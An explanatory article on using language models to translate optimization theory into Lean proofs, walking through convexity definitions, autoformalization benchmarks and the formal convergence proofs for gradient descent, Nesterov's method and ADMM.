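# Translating Optimization Theory into Machine-Checked Proofs with Language Models

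## Optimization algorithms, proof assistants and autoformalization

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics written for people into a formal language that a computer can check. Language models began to do it usefully in 2022, and by late 2026 they were translating whole research papers, including the proofs. One of the fields they now work on is optimization theory, which studies algorithms that search for the lowest value of a function and proves bounds on how many steps the search needs. The methods that train machine-learning models rely on this theory. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) notes that peer review is still the main check on proofs in the field.

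Following what the models do takes a little convex analysis and some acquaintance with a proof assistant.

### Five definitions

Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, collect the definitions from which most convergence proofs start. A function $f$ is *convex* if, for all points $x, y$ and every $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(tx+(1-t)y)\le t f(x)+(1-t)f(y).$$

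The chord between any two points on a convex function's graph never runs below the graph. For example, $x^2$ and $|x|$ are convex, but $x^2+3\sin^2 x$ is not. If a convex function $f$ has a gradient $\nabla f$ (the vector of its partial derivatives, or $f'$ in one variable), its graph also never falls below any of its tangents: $f(x)\ge f(y)+\langle\nabla f(y),x-y\rangle$, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product. Convergence proofs use this inequality very often.

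A function is *L-smooth* if its gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as the point does:

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\|\le L\|x-y\|.$$

The derivative of $x^2$ is $2x$, so $L=2$. The word "smooth" can mislead translators, because elsewhere in mathematics it usually means infinitely differentiable. The function $x^4$ is smooth in that sense, but the slope of its derivative $4x^3$ grows without bound, so no value of $L$ works.

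For *μ-strongly convex* functions, with $\mu>0$, the chord has to clear the graph by a definite margin:

$$f(tx+(1-t)y)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,t(1-t)\|x-y\|^2\le t f(x)+(1-t)f(y).$$

Equivalently, $f(x)-\frac{\mu}{2}\|x\|^2$ is convex. The function $x^2$ satisfies this condition with $\mu=2$, and the two sides of the defining inequality are then equal. The function $|x|$ does not satisfy it for any $\mu>0$ because it is straight on either side of zero, and $x^4$ does not because it is too flat near zero.

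Functions with kinks have no gradient at the kink, and a *subgradient* takes its place. A vector $\eta$ is a subgradient of $f$ at $x$ if

$$f(y)\ge f(x)+\langle\eta,y-x\rangle\quad\text{for every } y,$$

which makes it the slope of some line that touches the graph at $x$ and stays below it. At zero, $|x|$ has every number from $-1$ to $1$ as a subgradient. Write $\partial f(x)$ for the set of them all; then $x$ minimizes $f$ exactly when $0\in\partial f(x)$.

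Last comes the *proximal operator*, which looks for a low value of $g$ without straying far from $x$:

$$\operatorname{prox}_g(x)=\arg\min_u\; g(u)+\tfrac12\|u-x\|^2.$$

A lemma in the handbook states that $p=\operatorname{prox}_g(x)$ exactly when $x-p\in\partial g(p)$, which makes the operator easy to compute by hand. Take $g(u)=|u|$. If $p>0$, the only subgradient at $p$ is 1, so $p=x-1$, which requires $x>1$. By symmetry, $p=x+1$ when $x<-1$, and $p=0$ when $-1\le x\le 1$. The operator therefore moves each number one unit toward zero, or to zero if the number is less than one unit away. For example, it maps 3 to 2 and 0.4 to 0.

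### Three algorithms and their rates

Gradient descent takes repeated steps against the gradient, with a step size $\gamma>0$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\gamma\nabla f(x_t).$$

Suppose $f$ is convex and $L$-smooth and has a minimizer $x^*$, and suppose $0<\gamma\le 1/L$. Then, as Garrigos and Gower prove,

$$f(x_t)-\inf f\le\frac{\|x_0-x^*\|^2}{2\gamma t}.$$

A full statement of a convergence rate gives an explicit bound on an error and lists the conditions under which the bound holds. Textbooks shorten this to "$O(1/t)$", which drops the constant and often the conditions too. Whoever writes the formal version has to restore any missing conditions.

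The bound covers the worst function in the class, so a particular function may do much better. On $f(x)=x^2$ with $\gamma=1/4$ and $x_0=1$, each step halves $x$. After ten steps the true error is about one in a million, while the theorem promises only 0.2. Adding strong convexity to the conditions recovers much of the difference:

$$\|x_t-x^*\|^2\le(1-\gamma\mu)^t\|x_0-x^*\|^2.$$

Optimization researchers call this linear convergence, although the error shrinks geometrically. The left side of the inequality is also now the distance to the minimizer, whereas the previous theorem bounded the gap in function value. Readers easily miss this difference on paper, but the two bounds are different theorems when stated formally.

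Nesterov's accelerated method adds momentum. In the simple form that Su, Boyd and Candès (2015), in *A Differential Equation for Modeling Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, use, it starts from $y_0=x_0$ and alternates two lines:

$$x_k=y_{k-1}-s\nabla f(y_{k-1}),\qquad y_k=x_k+\frac{k-1}{k+2}(x_k-x_{k-1}).$$

For convex $L$-smooth $f$ and step size $s\le 1/L$ the bound is

$$f(x_k)-f(x^*)\le\frac{2\|x_0-x^*\|^2}{s(k+1)^2}.$$

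With $L=1$, a starting distance of 1 and a target error of one in a million, gradient descent is guaranteed to reach the target within 500,000 steps and Nesterov's method within 1,414. No method that uses only gradients at successive points can improve on the order $1/k^2$. But Nesterov's method can increase the function value on some steps, so a proof cannot simply show that every step lowers it.

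The convergence guarantee is sensitive to the fraction in the second line. Su and colleagues replaced $\frac{k-1}{k+2}$ with $\frac{k-1}{k+r-1}$ and found that the $1/k^2$ guarantee holds if and only if $r\ge 3$. The original has $r=3$, the smallest value that works, so miscopying $k+2$ as $k+1$ gives $r=2$ and makes the theorem false.

ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, handles problems that split into two parts joined by a linear constraint. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Formalization of Algorithms for Optimization with Block Structures*, treat the problem of minimizing $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$ subject to $A_1x_1+A_2x_2=b$. Write $c(x_1,x_2)=A_1x_1+A_2x_2-b$ for the amount by which a pair of points violates the constraint. The method works on the augmented Lagrangian, which adds to the objective a quadratic penalty of weight $\rho>0$ and a price $y$ for the violation:

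$$L_\rho(x_1,x_2,y)=\frac{\rho}{2}\|c(x_1,x_2)\|^2+\langle y,c(x_1,x_2)\rangle+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2).$$

Each round minimizes over one block, then over the other, then adjusts the price. The new first block, $x_1^{k+1}$, is the value of $x_1$ that minimizes $L_\rho(x_1,x_2^k,y^k)$. With that value fixed, the new second block, $x_2^{k+1}$, is the value of $x_2$ that minimizes $L_\rho(x_1^{k+1},x_2,y^k)$. The price then changes in proportion to the remaining violation, with a step-size factor $\tau$:

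$$y^{k+1}=y^k+\tau\rho\,c(x_1^{k+1},x_2^{k+1}).$$

A one-variable example is to use the algorithm to minimize $\frac12(x_1-3)^2+|x_2|$ subject to $x_1=x_2$, with $\rho=\tau=1$ and all variables starting at zero. The second minimization is a proximal step for $|x|$. The successive values of $x_1$ are 1.5, 1.25, 1.625, 1.8125 and so on, converging to the correct minimizer, $\operatorname{prox}_{|\cdot|}(3)=2$.

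Unlike the other two theorems, the one for ADMM guarantees that the iterates converge to a point satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard equations for a constrained optimum, but gives no rate. It also has more conditions, any of which a translator can omit. Both functions must be convex and lower semicontinuous (the value at a point never exceeds the limit of values around it), a solution must exist, and the constraint must satisfy Slater's regularity condition. Each of the two minimizations must have a unique solution, both matrices must have full rank, and $\tau$ must lie strictly between 0 and $(1+\sqrt5)/2$.

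### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is software in which people, or models, write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and which checks every inference. Isabelle and Coq are two well-known ones. Nearly all the recent work on optimization uses Lean. Here is a complete Lean theorem about gradient descent on $f(x)=x^2$:

```lean
theorem gd_step (x γ : ℝ) (h0 : 0 ≤ γ) (h1 : γ ≤ 1) :
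    (x - γ * (2 * x)) ^ 2 ≤ x ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg (mul_nonneg h0 (sub_nonneg.2 h1)) (sq_nonneg x)]
```

The first two lines, up to `:=`, are the formal statement. They give the theorem's name, two real numbers `x` and `γ`, two hypotheses labeled `h0` and `h1`, and, after the colon, the conclusion. The statement means that one step of gradient descent with a step size between 0 and 1 never increases $x^2$.

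The word `by` opens the proof. Lean then displays the *goal*, which is the inequality still to prove, and the facts available for proving it. A *tactic* is a command that proves the goal or reduces it to simpler ones. Here, the tactic `nlinarith` tries to derive the inequality by combining known ones, and the brackets supply the fact it needs, $\gamma(1-\gamma)x^2\ge 0$. The difference between the two sides of the goal is four times that quantity. Longer proofs go through many goals. For example, the tactic `induction` replaces a claim about every iteration $k$ with one goal for the start and one for the step from $k$ to $k+1$. According to *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* (2026), a user typically writes such a proof in an editor while watching the goals change.

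An author who doesn't have a proof yet can write `sorry` in the third line. Lean then accepts the theorem with a warning, and the development stays unfinished until a proof replaces it. This helps with planning, since the author can state twenty lemmas first and prove them later.

The lemmas inside the brackets, the tactic and the real numbers come from Mathlib, Lean's large community library. After the script runs, Lean passes the finished proof to its kernel, a small trusted program that accepts or rejects it. Acceptance means that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses, but the statement may not mean what its author thinks, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*.

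### Three tasks under one name

People use "autoformalization" for at least three jobs, and the success rates they quote are not comparable across them.

The narrowest task is translating a statement. The input is a sentence such as "with step size at most 1, a gradient step never increases $x^2$", and the output is the first two lines of the code above. Even this simple example requires judgment, because the sentence doesn't say that step sizes are nonnegative, and without that assumption (`h0`) the formal statement is false. With `γ ≤ 1/2` in place of `γ ≤ 1`, the statement is true and provable but narrower than its source. Lean accepts either statement as long as the syntax is right. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways in which a statement compiles but is still wrong: a missing assumption, a weaker conclusion, a changed quantifier, or a neighboring theorem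 that is easier to prove. Compiling is therefore a much weaker test than faithfulness, and the more useful measure is the share of statements that a careful reader judges to keep the meaning, assumptions and scope of the source.

Proving is a separate task in which the system is given a formal statement and has to replace `sorry` with a proof. The completion rate is the share of statements for which the system finds a proof that Lean accepts, with the statement unchanged. Because Lean checks the proofs, the rate is objective and easy to obtain. It depends on how many attempts the system gets, so pass@32, which counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts works, is more generous than pass@1. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs for such systems. A whole-proof generator writes the entire script at once, so one bad line makes the whole proof fail. A step-level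 prover proposes one tactic, reads the new goal and searches through a tree of possible steps. The paper's benchmark, OptBench, has 400 optimization problems in which the formal statement is given and the system has to prove it.

A completion rate doesn't measure translation, because the benchmark's builders have already translated the statements. This can take considerable work. CAM-Bench has 1,000 Lean statements drawn from 778 textbook exercises, and for each exercise a pipeline of language models first recovered the definitions, notation and assumptions that the book had introduced pages earlier. Long and colleagues left out exercises when they could not recover this missing context. This keeps the benchmark reliable, but the completion rate then excludes some of the exercises that are hardest to translate.

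The third job is formalizing a whole source, including the algorithm, every definition, the theorem, the proof, and whatever theory the library lacks. The system writes the formal statement and definitions itself, so an accepted proof may concern the wrong object. An end-to-end success rate would have to count only developments that are both complete and faithful to the source, and Lean can check only completeness. Wang and colleagues therefore had people grade their system's work on a seven-point scale, alongside model judges.

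### From first demonstrations to coding agents

Formalization by hand is slow. In *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Weng, Du and colleagues (2025) note that formalizing the Four Color Theorem took nearly five years and Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing more than ten. Attempts to automate formalization predate large language models. *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization* (2023) cites neural-translation experiments from 2018 and 2020 by Qingxiang Wang, Cezary Kaliszyk and Josef Urban, with Chad Brown joining for the second. Training data was scarce because almost nobody writes the same theorem in both English and code, so the supervised experiments relied on synthetic pairs that the Mizar system generated.

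The turning point came in May 2022, when Wu, Jiang and colleagues gave general-purpose models a few example translations and then a new competition problem to translate into Isabelle (*Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, 2022). They inspected 150 translations by Codex, OpenAI's code model, and found 38 perfect, or 25.3%. The most common failures were mismatches between the concepts in the problem and Isabelle's definitions. For a problem about a "linear function", Codex wrote `linear f`, as though Isabelle already defined that term in the sense the problem needed. In a separate experiment, they trained an existing prover on proofs of the machine-translated statements, and its success rate on the miniF2F benchmark rose from 29.6% to 35.2%. Neither the 25.3% translation rate nor the 35.2% proof completion rate measures how well models formalize a whole source.

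Benchmarks guided research for the next few years, and most of them tested proving. Weng and colleagues count 488 problems in miniF2F, mainly from olympiads and school mathematics, and 657 in PutnamBench, from the Putnam university competition. ProofNet has 374 problems from undergraduate textbooks in pure mathematics and also tests translation. Benchmarks included little applied mathematics until OptBench and CAM-Bench were released in April and May 2026.

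By then, coding agents could keep working on a formalization for as long as someone paid for it. These are language models that write a file, run the Lean compiler, read the errors and try again. Liehr and colleagues, three mathematicians who began formalizing their own papers in February and March 2026, needed custom workflows at first. By November they considered most of this customization unnecessary and offered a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that relies on no outside results except those in Mathlib. In optimization, *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes AutoOPT, a system that formalized the convergence theory of a new accelerated gradient method in 7,384 lines of Lean. Wang and colleagues report 33 finished developments with no `sorry`, averaging nearly 15,000 lines each.

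### Why optimization is a useful test

Those line counts look odd next to the original proofs. Garrigos and Gower's proof of the $1/t$ bound for gradient descent takes about a page. The steps are to expand a square, apply the tangent inequality for convexity and a matching one for smoothness, and sum the results. A good undergraduate can follow it, so when a model fails to formalize such a proof, the reason is probably not a lack of mathematical depth.

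Missing theory is a likelier one. In *Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Mathlib defined convex functions but had no subgradients, no proximal operator, and no tangent inequality for functions of several variables. They supplied these in Optlib, a separate library built on Mathlib. Stochastic optimization uses a random estimate of the gradient at each step, and Wang and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that its definitions and connecting lemmas were still largely absent. A convergence theorem often cannot be stated until somebody writes the definitions, whereas a competition problem needs little beyond what Mathlib already has.

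Provers trained on olympiad problems have also had little exposure to optimization. Li, Nie and colleagues measured the perplexity of one such model on several sets of Lean proofs (higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well). Perplexity averaged 2.61 on proofs found by model-guided search, 2.88 on a formalized real-analysis textbook and 3.20 on a formalized convex-analysis textbook.

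Wang and colleagues give an example of a step that a paper proof can leave unstated. Stochastic mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent, works with noisy gradient estimates $G(x,\xi)$, where $\xi$ is the random sample. The textbook assumption is that the noise averages out for each fixed $x$, so that $\mathbb{E}_\xi[G(x,\xi)]=g(x)$. The proof then applies this fact, without comment, at the current iterate $x_t$, which is random because it depends on earlier samples. In Lean, this step requires a bridge lemma, an intermediate result that connects what the proof needs to what the library contains, along with conditions that make the expectations well defined. The lemma can be proved only if the formal model of the algorithm specifies how $x_t$ depends on past samples and how the new sample is drawn. A model without those details still compiles, and the gap is discovered only when the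 proof reaches that step.

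## The convergence proofs of gradient descent, Nesterov acceleration and ADMM in Lean

Optlib contains human-written Lean proofs of the convergence theorems for all three algorithms. Li and colleagues circulated the proofs for gradient descent and Nesterov's method in 2024 and published them in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in 2025 as *Formalization of Convergence Rates of Four First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization*. The ADMM proof is in the paper on block structures, which Li and colleagues posted in 2025 and published in *Science China Mathematics* in 2026. Chenyi Li and Zaiwen Wen of Peking University worked on both papers, with different co-authors on each.

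### Gradient descent with step size 1/L

The proof starts from an upper bound on $f$. If $f$ is $L$-smooth, then for all points $x$ and $y$

$$f(y)\le f(x)+\langle\nabla f(x),y-x\rangle+\frac L2\|y-x\|^2.$$

The descent lemma says that, at any point $y$, $f$ lies above its tangent at $x$ by at most $\frac{L}{2}\|y-x\|^2$. The proof restricts $f$ to the segment from $x$ to $y$ by setting $g(t)=f(x+t(y-x))$. Smoothness implies that $g'(t)$ exceeds $g'(0)$ by at most $Lt\|y-x\|^2$, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives the bound. Li and colleagues use the same $g$ in Lean, but instead of integrating, they apply a mean-value theorem from Mathlib that compares two functions through their derivatives.

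In Lean the lemma has roughly this form, with `E` a complete inner product space:

```lean
theorem descent_lemma {f : E → ℝ} {f' : E → E} {L : NNReal}
    (grad : ∀ p, HasGradientAt f (f' p) p)
    (lip : LipschitzWith L f') (p q : E) :
    f q ≤ f p + inner ℝ (f' p) (q - p) + L / 2 * ‖q - p‖ ^ 2
```

The hypothesis `grad` means that $f$ is differentiable everywhere, with gradient `f'`. Textbooks rarely list this separately, since "the gradient is $L$-Lipschitz" already presupposes a gradient. In Lean, a translator who writes `LipschitzWith L (gradient f)` without also assuming differentiability states a false descent lemma, because Mathlib defines `gradient f` to be zero wherever $f$ has no derivative. For example, the function that equals 1 at rational numbers and 0 at irrational ones has no derivative anywhere, so its `gradient f` is zero everywhere and is Lipschitz with any constant.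 But the function jumps by 1 between points that are arbitrarily close, so the descent lemma fails for it.

Now put in one step of the algorithm. With $x=x_i$ and $y=x_{i+1}=x_i-\frac1L\nabla f(x_i)$, the lemma becomes

$$f(x_{i+1})\le f(x_i)-\frac1{2L}\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2,$$

so the function value never rises. The tangent inequality for convex functions, taken at $x_i$ and compared with the minimizer $x^*$, gives

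$$f(x_i)\le f(x^*)+\langle\nabla f(x_i),x_i-x^*\rangle.$$

The Lean counterpart assumes `ConvexOn ℝ univ f`, where `univ` is the whole space, and the same gradient hypothesis as before. Li and colleagues prove it twice, once for Mathlib's general derivative and once for the gradient as a vector.

Add the two inequalities and write $f^*$ for $f(x^*)$:

$$f(x_{i+1})-f^*\le\langle\nabla f(x_i),x_i-x^*\rangle-\frac1{2L}\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2.$$

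The right side is a difference of two squared distances. To see this, expand $\|x_{i+1}-x^*\|^2=\|x_i-x^*-\frac1L\nabla f(x_i)\|^2$ and collect terms. The result is the one-step bound:

$$f(x_{i+1})-f^*\le\frac L2\left(\|x_i-x^*\|^2-\|x_{i+1}-x^*\|^2\right).$$

A textbook proof can describe this step as completing the square, but the Lean proof has to expand the squared norm with a library lemma, pull the factor $1/L$ out of the inner product, and cancel $L$ against it. Cancelling requires $L\neq0$. Neither the term $1/L$ nor the Lipschitz hypothesis rules out $L=0$, because Lean defines $1/0$ as 0 and `LipschitzWith 0` is a legitimate hypothesis (the gradient is constant). The theorem therefore has to assume $L>0$ separately.

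Next, sum the one-step bound from $i=0$ to $i=k-1$. Each distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and the last. Such a sum *telescopes*:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\bigl(f(x_{i+1})-f^*\bigr)\le\frac L2\left(\|x_0-x^*\|^2-\|x_k-x^*\|^2\right)\le\frac L2\|x_0-x^*\|^2.$$

Because the values never rise, each of the $k$ terms on the left is at least $f(x_k)-f^*$. Replace them all by that last gap and divide by $k$:

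$$f(x_k)-f^*\le\frac{L\|x_0-x^*\|^2}{2k}.$$

For $L=10$, an initial distance of 1 and $k=100$, the bound is $10/200=0.05$.

### The sum, the division and the minimizer

The last two displays take a few lines on paper and omit most of the bookkeeping. Here is a complete Lean proof of just this part, where `a i` stands for the gap $f(x_i)-f^*$, `d i` for the squared distance $\|x_i-x^*\|^2$, and `c` for $L/2$.

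```lean
theorem rate_from_steps (a d : ℕ → ℝ) (c : ℝ) (k : ℕ)
    (hc : 0 ≤ c) (hd : ∀ i, 0 ≤ d i) (hk : 0 < k)
    (mono : ∀ i, a (i + 1) ≤ a i)
    (step : ∀ i, a (i + 1) ≤ c * (d i - d (i + 1))) :
    a k ≤ c * d 0 / k := by
  have acc : ∀ n : ℕ, n * a n ≤ c * (d 0 - d n) := by
    intro n
    induction n with
    | zero => simp
    | succ n ih =>
      have h := mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left (mono n)
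        (Nat.cast_nonneg n : (0:ℝ) ≤ n)
      push_cast
      nlinarith [step n]
  have hk' : (0:ℝ) < k := by exact_mod_cast hk
  rw [le_div_iff₀ hk']
  nlinarith [acc k, mul_nonneg hc (hd k)]
```

The intermediate claim `acc` is the telescoped inequality with the sum already replaced by $n$ times its smallest term. Induction proves it directly, without a sum or an index range to get wrong. A more literal translation of the textbook proof sums over `Finset.range k`, Lean's name for the set $\{0,\dots,k-1\}$. The summand must then be `a (i + 1)`, because with `a i` the sum would start at $f(x_0)-f^*$, which no one-step bound covers. Language models' proofs often fail at sums like this.

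One problem in the OptBench benchmark is a lemma for this step. The OptProver paper (Li et al.) states that a sum of decreasing values over `Finset.range (n+1)` is at least $n+1$ times the value at index $n+2$. The last term of the sum has index $n+1$, so using the value at that index instead would give a slightly stronger lemma. The difference matters only if another proof requires the stronger version.

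The hypothesis `hk` corresponds to the condition "for all $k\ge1$". Fawzi's *Topics in Convex Optimisation* (2019) includes this condition in the written theorem, but many authors leave it out. On paper, nobody would apply a bound with $k$ in the denominator to $k=0$. In Lean, however, division by zero gives zero, so without `hk` the theorem would state at $k=0$ that $f(x_0)\le f^*$, which is false unless the algorithm starts at a minimizer.

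Li and colleagues avoid a zero denominator in two ways. For gradient descent they shift the index, so the theorem bounds $f(x_{k+1})$ with $k+1$ in the denominator and holds for every natural number $k$. For the proximal gradient method they let $k$ range over `ℕ+`, Lean's type of positive natural numbers. Their prose is less careful. It gives the gradient descent bound for all $k\in\mathbb N$ with $2\alpha k$ in the denominator, although the iterates start at $x_0$. The displayed corollary for the lasso, a regression problem, has `∀ k` with no type and $2k$ in the denominator. In Lean that $k$ would range over all natural numbers, including 0, so the compiled code presumably differs from the display.

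The line for `hk'` is needed because the step counter $k$ is a natural number, the bound is real, and Lean keeps the two types apart. `hk` is a fact about the natural number, and `hk'` is the same fact about its copy in the reals. The tactics `push_cast` and `exact_mod_cast` help convert facts between the two types. The written proof uses one symbol for both numbers, so it has nothing to prove here. An Isabelle version, in *Theory Gradient_Descent_Convergence*, makes the same kind of detail explicit with a hypothesis `N > 0`, a sum over `n < N`, and a function `real` that converts `N`. These details come from proof assistants generally and have little to do with Lean in particular.

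In one respect the formal theorem is stronger than the written one. Fawzi assumes, like most textbook authors, that some point $x^*$ attains the minimum. The Lean code above has no hypothesis that the gaps `a i` are nonnegative, and the derivation never used the fact that $x^*$ is a minimizer. Any comparison point $z$ works:

$$f(x_k)\le f(z)+\frac{L\|x_0-z\|^2}{2k}\quad\text{for every } z.$$

Li and colleagues noticed this only while formalizing, so they stated their Lean theorem for an arbitrary point. The extra generality is useful when no minimizer exists. For example, the logistic loss $f(x)=\ln(1+e^{-x})$ is $\frac14$-smooth and has infimum 0, but no point attains it. The same happens in logistic regression when a line separates the two classes perfectly. The textbook theorem doesn't apply to this loss, but the Lean theorem still gives a bound. Starting from $x_0=0$, with $k=100$ and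 $z=4.6$, it bounds $f(x_{100})$ by about 0.037, compared with an initial value of 0.69.

Their theorem for strongly convex functions does assume a minimizer, and has to, because it bounds $\|x_k-x^*\|$ itself.

### What Nesterov's proof adds

With step size $1/L$, the bound for Nesterov's method is $2L\|x_0-x^*\|^2/(k+1)^2$. For the same numbers ($L=10$, distance 1, $k=100$), that is $20/101^2\approx0.00196$, about 25 times smaller than gradient descent's 0.05. Gradient descent would need 2,551 steps to guarantee the same bound. The two bounds are equal after one step, and Nesterov's is smaller at every later step.

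The descent lemma and the tangent inequality are still the main ingredients. Applied to one step from $y_k$ to $x_{k+1}=y_k-\frac1L\nabla f(y_k)$, they give the same one-step bound as before, for any comparison point $u$:

$$f(x_{k+1})-f(u)\le\frac L2\left(\|y_k-u\|^2-\|x_{k+1}-u\|^2\right).$$

The difficulty is that this sum doesn't telescope. The step starts from $y_k$ and ends at $x_{k+1}$, while the next one starts from $y_{k+1}$, a different point. The remedy is an auxiliary sequence. Set $\gamma_k=2/(k+2)$, let $v_0=x_0$, and for $k\ge1$ let

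$$v_k=x_{k-1}+\frac1{\gamma_{k-1}}(x_k-x_{k-1}).$$

This point lies on the line through the last two iterates, and for $k>1$ it lies beyond the newer one. A short calculation shows that $y_k=(1-\gamma_k)x_k+\gamma_kv_k$, so the momentum step amounts to averaging $x_k$ with $v_k$. Now choose $u=(1-\gamma_k)x_k+\gamma_kx^*$, a mixture of the current iterate and the minimizer. Then $y_k-u=\gamma_k(v_k-x^*)$ and $x_{k+1}-u=\gamma_k(v_{k+1}-x^*)$, and the distances on the right do line up from one step to the next. Convexity gives $f(u)\le(1-\gamma_k)f(x_k)+\gamma_kf^*$. Writing $\delta_k=f(x_k)-f^*$ and dividing by $\gamma_k^2$,

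$$\frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\gamma_k^2}+\frac L2\|v_{k+1}-x^*\|^2\le\frac{1-\gamma_k}{\gamma_k^2}\,\delta_k+\frac L2\|v_k-x^*\|^2.$$

Everything now depends on the coefficient of $\delta_k$. If it is at most $1/\gamma_{k-1}^2$, then the quantity

$$\mathcal E_k=\frac{\delta_k}{\gamma_{k-1}^2}+\frac L2\|v_k-x^*\|^2$$

never increases. Such a quantity is called an energy function or Lyapunov function. It depends on two consecutive iterates, because $v_k$ does. The function value can rise on some steps while the energy still falls. For $\gamma_k=2/(k+2)$ the coefficient is $k(k+2)/4$ and the limit is $(k+1)^2/4$, so the condition holds with $\frac14$ to spare. Li and colleagues state the condition for general step sizes $t_k$ as $(1-\gamma_k)t_k/\gamma_k^2\le t_{k-1}/\gamma_{k-1}^2$. At the first step $\gamma_0=1$, so the term with $\delta_0$ vanishes and $\mathcal E_1\le\frac L2\|x_0-x^*\|^2$. Since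 $\delta_k\le\gamma_{k-1}^2\mathcal E_k$, the rate follows.

The derivation needs $x^*$ to be a minimizer when it replaces the coefficient of $\delta_k$ by a larger one, which is valid only if $\delta_k\ge0$, that is, if $f(x_k)\ge f(x^*)$. The Lean theorem for Nesterov's method therefore assumes that `xm` is a minimizer, whereas the one for gradient descent does not. This difference is not visible in two textbook theorems that both begin "let $x^*$ be a minimizer".

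Li and colleagues formalize the method for a sum $f+h$, where $h$ may have kinks and each gradient step on $f$ is followed by a proximal step on $h$. With $h=0$ this reduces to the method above. Setting the preprint's prose beside its Lean code turns up two discrepancies, and in both the code is right. The written algorithm computes $y_k$ from $x_k$ and then $x_k$ from $y_k$, which is circular; in the code the second line computes `x (k + 1)`. The more serious one is in the theorem. In prose it allows any fixed step size $t$ between 0 and $1/L$ and still gives the bound $2L\|x_0-x^*\|^2/(k+1)^2$. This is false for small steps. Take $f(x)=5x^2$, so that $L=10$, and start at $x_0=1$ with a minute $t$. After two steps the iterate has hardly moved and the gap is still close to 5, but the stated bound is $20/9\approx2.2$. In the Lean class the step size equals $1/L$ exactly, and for that value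 the theorem is true. (For general $t$ the bound needs $1/t$ in place of $L$.)

The Lean version applies the momentum formula for $y_k$ at every natural number $k$, including 0, even though the formula refers to $x_{k-1}$. This is harmless because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. `0 - 1` is therefore `0`, so the formula multiplies $x_0-x_0$ by zero and gives $y_0=x_0$ as intended. In a later version of the class, *SITA* (Li, Ma et al., 2025) restricts the formula to positive $k$ and defines $y_0$ on a separate line, which makes the class easier to compare with a textbook.

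### What ADMM's proof adds

For ADMM, the gap in function value no longer measures progress. In the example from the previous section, which minimizes $\frac12(x_1-3)^2+|x_2|$ subject to $x_1=x_2$, the first round gives $x_1=1.5$ and $x_2=0.5$. The objective is then 1.625, below the constrained minimum of 2.5, because the pair violates the constraint.

The proof instead measures the distance to a solution in all the variables, including the multiplier $y$ (the "price" from the algorithm's definition). A solution is a triple $(x_1^*,x_2^*,y^*)$ that satisfies the KKT conditions

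$$-A_1^{\!\top}y^*\in\partial f_1(x_1^*),\qquad -A_2^{\!\top}y^*\in\partial f_2(x_2^*),\qquad A_1x_1^*+A_2x_2^*=b.$$

In the example it is $(2,2,1)$. Write $r^k=A_1x_1^k+A_2x_2^k-b$ for the violation after round $k$. The energy function that Li and colleagues formalize is

$$\Phi_k=\frac1{\tau\rho}\|y^k-y^*\|^2+\rho\|A_2(x_2^k-x_2^*)\|^2+\max(1-\tau,\,1-\tau^{-1})\,\rho\|r^k\|^2.$$

In the example, $\rho=\tau=1$, so the last term is zero, and $\Phi$ takes the values 5, 2.25, 0.5625 and 0.1406. A single block can still move away from its limit during a round, as $x_1$ does when its distance from its limit 2 rises from 0.5 after the first round to 0.75 after the second.

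To prove that $\Phi$ decreases, start from the two minimizations inside each round. Since $x_1^k$ minimizes the augmented Lagrangian in its first argument, zero is a subgradient there. Writing this condition out and substituting the update rule for $y$ gives a vector that must be a subgradient of $f_1$ at $x_1^k$:

$$u^k=-A_1^{\!\top}\left[y^k+(1-\tau)\rho\,r^k+\rho A_2(x_2^{k-1}-x_2^k)\right]\in\partial f_1(x_1^k).$$

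The second block gives a similar vector $v^k\in\partial f_2(x_2^k)$, without the last term. If the algorithm had converged, $r^k$ and the change in $x_2$ would be zero, and the two memberships would be the KKT conditions. The proof then compares these subgradients with the ones at the solution. Subgradients of a convex function are monotone, meaning that $\langle u-u',x-x'\rangle\ge0$ whenever $u\in\partial f(x)$ and $u'\in\partial f(x')$. Adding the inequalities for both blocks and rearranging at some length leads to

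$$\Phi_k-\Phi_{k+1}\ge m\rho\left(\|A_2(x_2^{k+1}-x_2^k)\|^2+\frac1\tau\|r^{k+1}\|^2\right),$$

where $m$ is the smaller of $\tau$ and $1+\tau-\tau^2$. This explains the odd upper limit on $\tau$ in the theorem. For positive $\tau$, the factor $m$ is positive exactly when $1+\tau-\tau^2>0$, which means $\tau<(1+\sqrt5)/2$. Li and colleagues split the argument into cases for $\tau$ below and above 1. Their Lean lemma runs over positive $k$ only, and for good reason: $x_2^0$ is an arbitrary starting point that no minimization produced, so $v^0$ need not be a subgradient of anything.

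The right side is obviously nonnegative on paper, but when OptProver, the model that Li and colleagues trained on optimization, proved a claim of this sort from the ADMM analysis, its script ran to more than a hundred lines. Li and colleagues attribute the length to the strictness of formal inequalities. That explains part of it, but many of the lines only reorder goals or negate a hypothesis and then undo the negation, so a person could surely write a shorter proof.

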